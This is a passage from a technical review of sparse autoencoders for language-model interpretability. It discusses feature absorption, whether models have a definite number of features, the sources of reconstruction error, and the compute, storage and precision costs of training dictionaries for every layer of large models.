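On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of similar design. It needed only one feature to identify each first letter, while the ordinary SAE needed about three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary SAE, and took about 50% longer to train. If explained variance grows with dictionary size at the rate measured on Llama-3.1 8B, recovering the lost two points would take at most one doubling of the dictionary. Most of the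 quality measures also held steady or improved as the Matryoshka dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, whereas those of other designs often got worse. Absorption therefore looks like a flaw in the usual training objective that researchers can largely fix, rather than a reason to avoid large dictionaries.

### Is there a total to find?

Even without absorption, a model may not have a definite number of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature in the set breaks down into simpler ones. They argue that SAEs do not find such a set, whatever their dictionary size.

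A dictionary could keep growing long after it had found every basic concept, by adding features for combinations of concepts. Suppose that a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each pair, such as "blue square", and then only one has to be active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they represent no new concepts. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the choice is between 30 features and 1,000.

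Leask and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries do this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE had only 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each original one. It broke down the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. But the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein feature probably contains information that these parts leave out. The result suggests that large dictionaries contain many partial combinations, but it is weaker evidence that a few thousand basic features would be enough.

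The count also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features each, for the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Together they would contain roughly 220,000 different features, and a third run would presumably add more.

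Another possibility is that some concepts do not correspond to single directions. The days of the week, for instance, may lie on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with four features or with dozens that each respond to a shorter arc, and each added feature lowers the loss slightly. Michaud and colleagues worry that large dictionaries may use most of their features on common shapes like this, which they call feature manifolds, instead of finding rare concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

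Whether this happens depends on two exponents. Let the frequency of the $i$th most common concept fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on a manifold fall as $m^{-\beta}$ when it has $m$ features. If every concept is a manifold and β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found grows only as

$$n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.163, finding ten times as many concepts would take about 20 times as many features.

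The GPT-4 exponent at 32 active features is 0.163, but nobody knows whether it reflects α or β, because the loss follows a power law either way. The frequency threshold can't distinguish the two cases either, because in both the model predicts that the frequency of the rarest concept covered falls slightly faster than $1/n$, close to what Templeton and colleagues saw. The threshold rule could therefore hold for individual concepts even if most of the dictionary were going into manifolds. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but they note that SAEs stopped subdividing artificial manifolds early when the points also varied in distance from the centre. If real manifolds vary in the same way, the problem may be small.

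The best evidence for a definite total is a proof by Peng and colleagues that if activations are exact sums of a few directions from a fixed set, and those directions occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the set is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. The proof excludes a dictionary of coloured shapes, such as "blue square", because it assumes that the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary separately, so no single direction can match every mixture of the two. The theory also predicts that as dictionaries grow, they should keep the common features already found and add rarer ones.

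They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,000-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, so splitting may partly be a problem of medium-sized dictionaries.

These results may be compatible with the 30% overlap in Llama. A dictionary of 4,000 features contains mostly common concepts, which should be stable according to the theory. The rare features, which take up most of the resources, could still vary from run to run. The theory also requires researchers to choose the right number of active features, and it does not give the number of basic features in a given model.

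For now, a total number of features makes sense only relative to a level of detail. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes an ideal number of concepts for a layer. A dictionary with fewer features misses or merges concepts, and one with more has dead or duplicate features. But the ideal number depends on whether the analyst wants one feature for San Francisco or eleven, so the billion features in the earlier calculation are not an estimate of how many Claude 3 Sonnet contains.

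The number of features needed to cover a particular concept is easier to estimate. If the least-mentioned London borough appeared once per 50 million tokens, a dictionary would need about 50 million alive features to have a 50% chance of including it. That is about four times as many as Anthropic's largest dictionary has, and would take roughly 17 times the compute.

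## What do dictionaries leave unexplained, and can more size remove it?

Even a dictionary with a feature for every concept on an analyst's list can leave much of each activation unexplained. The amount left unexplained depends on the measure. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on a common measure of fidelity. But when they ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

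### Fidelity, lost compute and explained variance

Both figures come from the same kind of test. The researchers replace the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual and record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The fidelity score compares the rise in loss with the rise that results from setting the residual stream to zero:

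$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Setting the activations to zero erases everything that the earlier layers computed, so the loss becomes very high and even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model and 12 with zeros (made-up numbers). A fidelity of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18. Language models improve so slowly with compute that a developer might need ten times as much compute to lower the loss from 2.18 to 2. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison with training compute. That comparison still uses average loss, so GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may make different mistakes from a smaller model with the same loss.

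Explained variance is calculated without the later layers. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, reported at least 65% on Claude 3 Sonnet, but we can't tell from that figure how much the unexplained part matters to the model's output.

The ten-feature example from the first section shows why. The real activation was (6, 3, 2, 1) and the rebuilt one was (4, 2, 4, 2). If a later layer reads the sum of the first and third numbers, it gets 8 from both. If it reads the first minus the third, it gets 4 from the real activation and 0 from the rebuilt one. The squared error is 10 in both cases. More generally, for small errors,

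$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g \cdot (\hat{x} - x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which records how sensitive the loss is to each direction. An error costs a lot if it lies in a sensitive direction, even one along which activations vary little.

Within one model, reconstruction error and damage to predictions still move together. When Gao and colleagues changed only the dictionary size, the damage followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error. Comparisons between models are less reliable. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a log of some small experiments, compares SAEs for two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. With eight active features at a middle layer, explained variance was 81% on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one, but inserting the reconstruction raised the loss by 66% on the smaller model and 77% on the larger. The squared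 error per token was almost four times as large on the larger model. Its explained variance was higher only because that measure divides the error by the total variance, which was 18 times as large.

The experiment is weak evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct. The uncertainty ranges for the two losses overlapped, and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. In a rerun with 100 million tokens and 32 active features, the loss rose by 10% on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. The experiment is still a good reason to be cautious about explained variance.

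Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the problem to a few extremely large values that early layers write into the residual stream. These can put nearly all the variance along a single direction, which an SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1 - w}$$

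Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. With $w$ at about 99.9%, this left 33% of the variance not counted in $w$ unexplained. Rescaling activations before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, can greatly reduce the distortion, so the distortion does not affect every published figure equally.

### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

If the residual were mostly noise that the model ignores, there would be no need to remove it. Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small in 2024 by replacing activations with either their reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the real activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did, so the errors seemed to lie in directions that affect the model's output.

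The random errors in that comparison disturbed the model too little to be a fair baseline. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, in which the gap disappeared. These studies moved each activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. Such a difference stays within the directions the model uses, while a purely random error spreads over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, many of which the model may barely use.

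SAE errors do about as much damage as real variation in the activations would. They do not seem unusually harmful for their size, but an analyst cannot safely ignore them.

### What the residual may contain

The unexplained part could have several sources, and a larger dictionary would help with some much more than with others.

| Possible source | Example | Would more features help? |
|---|---|---|
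| Features too rare for the dictionary | A rarely mentioned London borough | Yes, at the prices calculated earlier |
| Unstructured noise | Random variation with no pattern | Hardly at all |
| Structure that is not a sparse sum of directions | Days of the week arranged on a circle | Yes, but possibly very slowly |
| Errors that the SAE introduces | Picking the wrong features, or the wrong strengths | Not by itself |

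Gao and colleagues suspected that poorly structured activity causes the floor in their scaling law, and noise is the extreme case of such activity. They also trained SAEs on pure random noise with 768 dimensions. According to Zaher and colleagues, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small, whose activations also have 768 dimensions. With an exponent of 0.04, halving the error would take about 34 million ($2^{25}$) times as many features, compared with about 14 times as many for GPT-2 small. If a layer mixed some noise with ordinary features, its error curve would fall at first and then flatten, as GPT-4's does.

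The SAE itself can also add errors. Its encoder picks the active features in one step, so it can pick the wrong ones. The large values that Delisle and Tan studied are another source of error. SAEs often build the dominant direction from dozens of features that each point partly in other directions, and those other parts then have to cancel out. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error on the rest of the activation fell by about a third on Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% to roughly 22%. It fell by only 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models they tested, so most of the residual there must have another source.

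### How much of the error is predictable?

Engels and colleagues tried to separate missing features from other kinds of error. If a dictionary lacks a feature for some concept, the error will contain that feature's direction whenever the concept is present. A linear map (a matrix applied to the activation) should be able to pick out that direction and predict this part of the error. It should be worse at predicting errors that depend on the activation in a complicated way.

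They tested this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because these are easier to reconstruct. They fitted the linear map on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. It predicted about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was more predictable, and a linear fit usually captured 70% to 95% of its variation between tokens. Small and large dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

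Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. In a dictionary of 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the two parts were about equal. As dictionaries grew with the number of active features held at about 60, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The same thing happened at layer 12 of the 2B model. At layers further from the middle, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, but there were too few SAEs to measure this well.

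If that pattern continues, a larger dictionary at a middle layer will remove only part of the residual. The researchers ran several more tests to check whether the two parts really differ:

- They trained new SAEs on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on linear error, and explanations of its features scored about 5 percentage points lower.
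- They added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the model. Both parts reduced the damage to predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so nonlinear error is not harmless either.
- They replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for a better set of active features. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error.

The last result makes a bad choice of features unlikely to be the main cause. The SAE could still be partly responsible, because the dictionary's directions stayed the same. The abstract of the journal version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes an "introduced error" from the SAE as one possible explanation of the findings. The differences in the first test are also small. If the nonlinear part contained no features, an SAE trained on it should presumably have done much worse.

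Some of the seemingly constant nonlinear error may also come from features too rare for even the largest of these dictionaries, rather than from anything dictionaries can never learn. A concept that occurs once per million tokens would probably not appear among the 150,000 activations used to fit the linear map. The map could not learn that concept's direction, so the error from missing it would count as nonlinear.

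Linear error can be hard to explain even though it is easy to predict. For Gemma 2 9B, the map that predicts it is a matrix of about 13 million numbers. Adding the map's output to the reconstruction would reduce the error, but an analyst would learn nothing from this about what was missing.

### Flat pieces on a curved surface

Zaher and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the activations. At the six Gemma layers with the most data, the activations near any given activation spread out in only about 15 to 26 independent directions, out of the thousands of dimensions available. They seem to lie on a curved surface of that many dimensions.

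For a given set of active features, the activations an SAE can produce form a flat region of space. Approximating a curved surface with these regions is like covering a football with flat tiles. Each tile touches the ball at the tile's centre, and the gap between them grows towards the edges. If the ball has a radius of 10 centimetres, the gap is about 0.5 millimetres at 1 centimetre from the centre and 2 millimetres at 2 centimetres. Halving the width of the tiles therefore reduces the gap at their edges to a quarter, but covering the ball takes four times as many tiles. On a surface with 20 dimensions, halving the width would take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many.

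The alternative is to use more features at once, so that the flat piece also includes the directions into which the surface bends. For a surface of $d$ dimensions, this can take up to

$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

active features. That is only 5 for a football, but 135 for a surface with 15 dimensions and 377 for one with 26. Zaher and colleagues mostly studied SAEs at 50 active features, which falls well short.

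The paper concludes that curvature leaves an error that extra features reduce only slowly at the sizes anyone can train. It also argues, less carefully, that at this sparsity some error would remain even with infinitely many features. This can't be strictly true, because an infinitely large dictionary can reconstruct anything. The difference hardly matters for a budget, since a millionfold increase in dictionary size is as unaffordable as an infinite one.

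### Testing the idea on Gemma

To test it, Zaher and colleagues took all 844 of Google's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which cover all 68 layers of the two models. For each layer they estimated how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows. They also took four measurements of the layer's geometry, using different text from the text on which they measured the errors:

- intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which nearby activations spread out
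- curvature, meaning how much worse a flat fit becomes when it has to cover 200 neighbouring activations instead of 30
- tangent variation, which is how much the best flat fit tilts from one activation to the next
- heterogeneity, or how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a small neighbourhood.

Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the differences between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Layers with more curvature improved more slowly. But geometry changes smoothly from the first layer to the last, so anything else that changes with depth could produce the same correlation. A flexible curve based only on a layer's depth accounted for 99% of the differences in both models.

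The researchers therefore divided each model's layers into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicted each block from the other three, leaving out the layers next to it. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means worse than guessing the average.

| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best curve based on depth alone | −0.29 | 0.18 |
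| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A formula fitted to one model's curvature also predicted the other model's layers well, with scores of 0.92 and 0.97. This is good evidence that geometry is a useful predictor, but it doesn't show whether geometry is the cause. Curves fitted to depth are known to be bad at predicting layers outside the fitted data, so they are easy to outperform. After Zaher and colleagues removed the smooth trend with depth, geometry could not predict what remained, nor could depth predict what remained after they accounted for geometry.

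The evidence about the floor is thinner, because only six layers, three in each model, had enough dictionary sizes to estimate it. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Three layers would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and would do so in both models about one time in 36. In the 2B model, the apparent exponent dropped from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose when the formula had no floor, but once a floor was included, the error above it fell about equally fast at all three layers. This suggests that higher curvature mainly raises the floor, which makes the whole curve look flatter.

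### The 150 artificial surfaces

In Gemma, layers with high curvature also tend to have high intrinsic dimension, so the researchers built 150 artificial surfaces to vary the two separately. The surfaces had between 4 and 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and 13 of them were exactly flat. For each surface, the researchers trained SAEs of five sizes, from 256 to 4,096 features. Every SAE had 32 features active at once and used the same stopping rule.

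The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.002%. On the curved ones, intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as dictionary size increased, compared with 9% for curvature. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained in the largest dictionary, accounting for 51% of the variation compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. These figures exclude surfaces with six dimensions or fewer, because 32 active features are enough to follow the bends of such a surface.

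This is the strongest part of the paper, since neither depth nor uneven training can explain the result. It shows that curvature can leave an error that shrinks only slowly as features are added. But each SAE had only a single smooth surface to learn, while a real activation probably combines many concepts, some on curves and some not. The error of a 4,096-feature dictionary is also not necessarily the lowest that a larger dictionary could reach.

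The Gemma results are also limited because most layers had only two dictionary sizes, which is enough to estimate a slope but not to tell whether the curve is levelling off. Both models belong to the same family, and Google probably undertrained its largest dictionaries. Nobody has yet repeated the analysis on another family with several well-trained sizes at every layer.

### Too few features or the wrong kind?

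The remaining error may come from having too few features. Larger dictionaries keep reducing the error and finding rarer concepts, so spending enough on size would eventually recover most of what is missing. Alternatively, SAEs may be the wrong tool for part of what the model represents, and money spent on size would mostly be wasted on that part.

Both are probably true, in proportions that change as dictionaries grow. The GPT-4 scaling law gives a rough idea, with a floor of 0.20 at 32 active features.

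| Dictionary size | Total error | Share of the error that more features can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 44% |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 33% |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 | 20% |

A shortage therefore describes the problem with small dictionaries better than the problem with large ones. The table depends on a floor that Gao and colleagues inferred from the shape of a curve, and a very long tail of rare features might bend the curve in a similar way. But the roughly constant nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers and the results on artificial surfaces also support this conclusion. More active features would not obviously solve the problem either, since raising their number from 32 to 128 in the GPT-4 law lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.18.

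The part of the residual attributed to a mismatch of method can still be interpretable. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days and colours along smooth curves and surfaces. The model uses this structure: when they moved an activation along one of these curves or surfaces, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's output also changed smoothly.

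As with the circle of weekdays, an SAE can represent such a surface with a few shared features or with many narrow ones. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs use a confusing mixture of both. Reconstruction error can still be low, so a drop in error doesn't guarantee that each feature makes sense on its own.

They could recover much of the structure afterwards by looking for groups of features that tend to fire together or to exclude each other. On artificial data with known surfaces, this reproduced the surfaces' shapes without any labels. On real models, they consider the method unreliable because many features respond to a mixture of things, but still the best one available. Grouping features also adds a step to the analysis. If a lab lowers its error by covering a temperature scale with 50 narrow features, it has to train them all, and then somebody has to work out that they belong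 to the same scale.

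## How much compute and storage does it take to train dictionaries for a whole model?

Training an SAE for every layer of Llama-3.1 8B can take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the model itself. But Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every feature of Claude 3 Sonnet would take more compute than training it did. These estimates are compatible because the compute needed rises roughly with the square of the number of features.

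### The cost of one dictionary

Researchers usually estimate training compute at six FLOPs per parameter per token. Two are for running the network forward (a multiplication and an addition), and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this rule to SAEs. A dictionary of $n$ features for activations of $d$ numbers has an encoder and a decoder with $nd$ parameters each, so training it on $T$ tokens costs

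$$6 \times 2nd \times T = 12\,n\,d\,T$$

Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. The largest dictionary that Koriagin and colleagues trained on it had 131,072 features, saw 1.28 billion tokens and explained 72% of the variance at a middle layer. By the formula, it cost

$$12 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 \times 1.28 \times 10^9 \approx 8.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOPs}$$

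Training one such SAE for each layer would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The SAEs would therefore add about 0.04% to the compute used to train the model. Collecting the activations would take less than a tenth as much compute as training the SAEs, because one forward pass gives the activations for all 32 layers.

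The calculation also gives the constant missing from the earlier estimate of interpretation's share of the budget. An ordinary transformer has roughly $12Ld^2$ parameters in its layers, so the share is about one sixth of $(n/d) \times (T/D)$.

The resources needed for training rise quickly with dictionary size. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the training text grows in proportion to the dictionary, which is probably necessary for finding rare concepts.

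| Features per layer | Tokens | Compute for 32 layers (FLOPs) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.04% |
| 1.3 million | 12.8 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 4% |
| 13 million | 128 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 4 times |
| 131 million | 1.28 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 370 times |

Training the SAEs takes more compute than pretraining the model once there are more than about 7 million features per layer. If the amount of training text only has to grow as $n^{0.65}$, as it did for reconstruction on GPT-4, that threshold rises to about 16 million, and the compute in the last row falls from 370 times pretraining to about 33 times.

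Training dictionaries the size of Anthropic's largest, with 34 million features, for every layer of Llama-3.1 8B would take between 3 and 24 times as much compute as pretraining the model, depending on how much text the dictionaries need. Anthropic hasn't disclosed Claude 3 Sonnet's size, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation for it, but Anthropic's claim is plausible. Templeton and colleagues called using that much compute untenable. They suggested reducing the compute needed to run SAEs, or learning rare features from less text.

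### What published dictionaries have cost

At the low end of the compute range, *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100 GPU-hours to train a single SAE on one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. A second SAE, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, took 352 GPU-hours with the same text and the same ratio of features to dimensions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is narrower, so by the formula its SAE should have needed only a little over half as many FLOPs. The formula covers only arithmetic, while GPU-hours also depend on how efficiently the code uses the GPUs.

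Lieberum and colleagues estimate that training Google's Gemma Scope took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, roughly 400 times the share in the Llama example. Most of the difference comes from the number of SAEs and the amount of text. They trained SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens, at three places in each layer instead of one, and made several versions with different sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000 SAEs.

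The formula accounts for much of this compute. Training an SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Covering three places in each of 42 layers, with about five versions at each place, takes some 630 SAEs and 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs. That is nearly half of the total, which was about 6 × 10²² FLOPs if we take it as a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. Training an SAE with a million features on twice as much text takes 16 times as much compute as training one with 131,072, and Google trained SAEs of that size at only three layers of each of the two smaller models.

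An SAE is so shallow that it processes training data very quickly, and Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep one supplied. They set up servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs, so that SAEs with different sparsity could share it.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained more than 1 trillion SAE and transcoder parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the first release. All five Gemma 3 models got the same sizes of residual-stream dictionary. For a fixed dictionary size and amount of text, SAE compute grows with the number of layers times their width, more slowly than the model's parameter count. But larger models seem to need more features to reach the same error, so the 27-billion-parameter model probably has the least complete dictionaries.

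### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

For very large models, running the model takes serious engineering even before SAE training starts. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed for simple code, this would have taken about a year.

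Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models quickly, partly by mixing tokens from unrelated documents in one batch and cutting long documents into pieces. The added code copies each activation into spare GPU memory, and a separate process moves it to the CPU and then to disk, so the model can keep running. The code then sorts the activations back into their original documents.

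Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Kimi K2 and used its features to steer the model's reasoning. Collecting that layer's activations took six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or about 480 GPU-hours. Each machine processed 14,000 tokens per second. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken close to a week. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, so saving them for all 61 layers would take about 2 petabytes.

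Model size has a fairly small effect on the compute needed to train an SAE on each layer. Kimi K2 has more than 100 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1 8B, but its residual stream, at 7,168 numbers, is less than twice as wide. Training an SAE with the same number of features on the same amount of text therefore takes less than twice as much compute per layer. Compute becomes a problem only if the larger model needs a much larger dictionary.

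### Searching less of the dictionary

One training step of an SAE contains six large matrix computations, each taking about $2nd$ FLOPs per token. In five of these, the code can skip inactive features, and nearly all features are inactive. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code to do this and estimate that it can reduce compute by up to a factor of six. The main drawback is the extra engineering work. They also had to split their 16-million-feature dictionary into 512 parts, which had to exchange scores for every token to find the overall top $k$.

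The remaining computation is the encoder's forward pass. It has to score every feature before anyone can know which ones are active. Mudide and colleagues avoid most of this work with the Switch SAE, which divides the dictionary into $N$ smaller SAEs, called experts. A small network, the router, looks at each activation and sends it to one expert, and only that expert's features get scores. If the router's own cost is negligible, training costs

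$$\frac{12\,n\,d\,T}{N}$$

The main tests of Switch SAEs used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and about 820 million tokens. At 32 active features, Switch SAEs could often reach the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. However, they did worse than TopK SAEs with the same total number of features, and adding experts widened the gap.

This is probably because features don't divide neatly between experts. If two experts both handle legal text in French, each needs its own features for French. Almost no features in a TopK SAE had a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity above 0.9), but 5% to 10% did in Switch SAEs. These copies take up space in the dictionary, and analysts have to label each one and find every copy of a concept's feature to check whether the concept is present.

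The loss can be small for residual streams. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and eight experts, explained variance fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%. The loss was larger for the outputs of MLP and attention layers. At one GPT-2 MLP, the fidelity score fell from 89% to 70%. The gap in reconstruction also narrowed as dictionaries grew, which is encouraging because the saving matters most for large dictionaries.

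### Replaying stored activations

Koriagin and colleagues tested how many unique activations an SAE needs if it can train on the same ones several times. They trained 96 SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, with four dictionary sizes and three training budgets, and varied the number of unique activations while keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. Explained variance rose quickly as unique activations increased, then levelled off. They could store 8 to 64 times fewer activations than the total and still come within half a percentage point of the best result.

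The 64-fold saving was for a dictionary of 16,000 features trained on 1.28 billion tokens, where 20 million unique activations were enough. Storage fell from 9.54 TiB to about 153 GiB. The dictionary of 131,072 features needed 160 million unique activations, or 1.19 TiB, an eightfold saving. At this training budget, the number of unique activations needed doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size.

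They fitted a formula that counts a repeated activation as worth less than a fresh one. With $U$ unique activations and $T$ training tokens, the number of repeats is $R = T/U - 1$, and the effective number of activations is

$$T_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

Here $R^*$ measures how many repeats remain useful. It falls as dictionaries grow, from about 24 for 16,000 features to 8 for 131,072. For the larger dictionary, going through 160 million activations eight times is worth about 910 million fresh ones, compared with the 1.28 billion that full storage would provide. With $n$ in thousands and $T_{\text{eff}}$ in millions, the explained variance is then

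$$0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,T_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

The loss from replay in this example is only about 0.3 percentage points.

The formula also predicts little gain from a larger dictionary. Its two subtracted terms shrink towards zero, so explained variance can't exceed 76% with 32 active features, however much compute is used. Going from the first row of the earlier table to the last would take a million times more compute and add about 4 percentage points. But this estimate extrapolates a thousandfold beyond the largest dictionary in the fit, and the GPT-4 law predicts a gain of about 15 points over the same range. In either case, the main reason to train so large a dictionary would be to find rare concepts.

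Replaying activations to save money is risky for rare concepts. If a feature occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the chance that none of $U$ independent activations contains it is $(1-p)^U$. A concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens would be missing from 160 million activations about 20% of the time, but almost never from 1.28 billion. Repeating the data cannot recover a missing concept, and its absence would barely lower explained variance.

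Replay also reduces compute much less than it reduces storage. Producing an activation at the middle of Llama-3.1 8B takes about 7 billion FLOPs, and training the SAE with 131,072 features on it takes another 6.4 billion. Using each activation eight times cuts the combined compute by a little less than half. With a million features, SAE training takes over 50 billion FLOPs per token, so the saving would be only about 12% even if producing activations took no compute.

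### Lower precision

Memory can limit a dictionary's size before compute does. A million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion parameters. Ordinary 32-bit training stores each parameter's value, its gradient and two running averages used by the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters). Together these take up about 77 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100 GPU, before the SAE has processed any text.

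*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire post by chanind-goodfire, showed that such an SAE can still train on one H100. The method stores the parameters in 16 bits and the running averages in 8. It also recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them, which halves memory use but makes each step 30% to 40% slower. At 262,144 features, where full precision still fits, lower precision alone cut memory use by 55% and made training 1.4 times as fast.

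The 8-bit running averages made no detectable difference to the reference design's performance on 113 standard classification tasks. They did much more harm on rare inputs with very large activations, such as the first token of a sequence. The experiments left this token out of SAE training to test how well the dictionaries handled it. On Gemma 2 2B, the error on first tokens with 8-bit averages was 23 times that of a full-precision SAE.

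Most of this damage came from rounding small updates away. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small changes survive on average, reduced the error to about twice the full-precision level. It used no extra memory and made each step about 1.6% slower.

The million-feature run lasted only 200 steps, enough to show that training fits in memory but not that the features are good. chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features. Each step takes about 0.8 seconds and covers 4,096 tokens, so training a single layer on the 16 billion tokens that Google used for its million-feature SAEs would take about 37 days.

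### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

Labs usually train one pretrained model further to make several products, such as a chatbot. If each version needed its own dictionaries, the compute and storage required would multiply. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the pretrained models' SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' own responses to users' prompts. They found that this produced good results faster than training from scratch, and they cite earlier work at Google DeepMind in which most features carried over.

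They give no figure for the saving, and it applies only to versions of the same model, so a newly pretrained model needs new dictionaries. A dictionary that starts from the old features may also be slower to learn the ones that chat training added, which could be the features of interest in safety work, although nobody has shown this slowdown for Gemma.

### Which savings change the growth rate?

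Sparse GPU code, lower precision and reuse each reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. Replay does too if the training text grows in proportion to the dictionary, because the number of unique activations then has to grow at the same rate. When compute grows with the square of $n$, a tenfold reduction allows only about 3.2 times as many features for the same compute.

Switch SAEs with a fixed number of experts are no different. If they kept their tenfold advantage at any size and sparse code saved another factor of six, training the 131-million-feature dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B would take about 6 times as much compute as pretraining the model, instead of 370 times.

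The growth rate changes only if the number of experts grows with the dictionary. The router then becomes expensive, since it has to score every expert. The number of parameters in use per token is

$$dN + \frac{2nd}{N}$$

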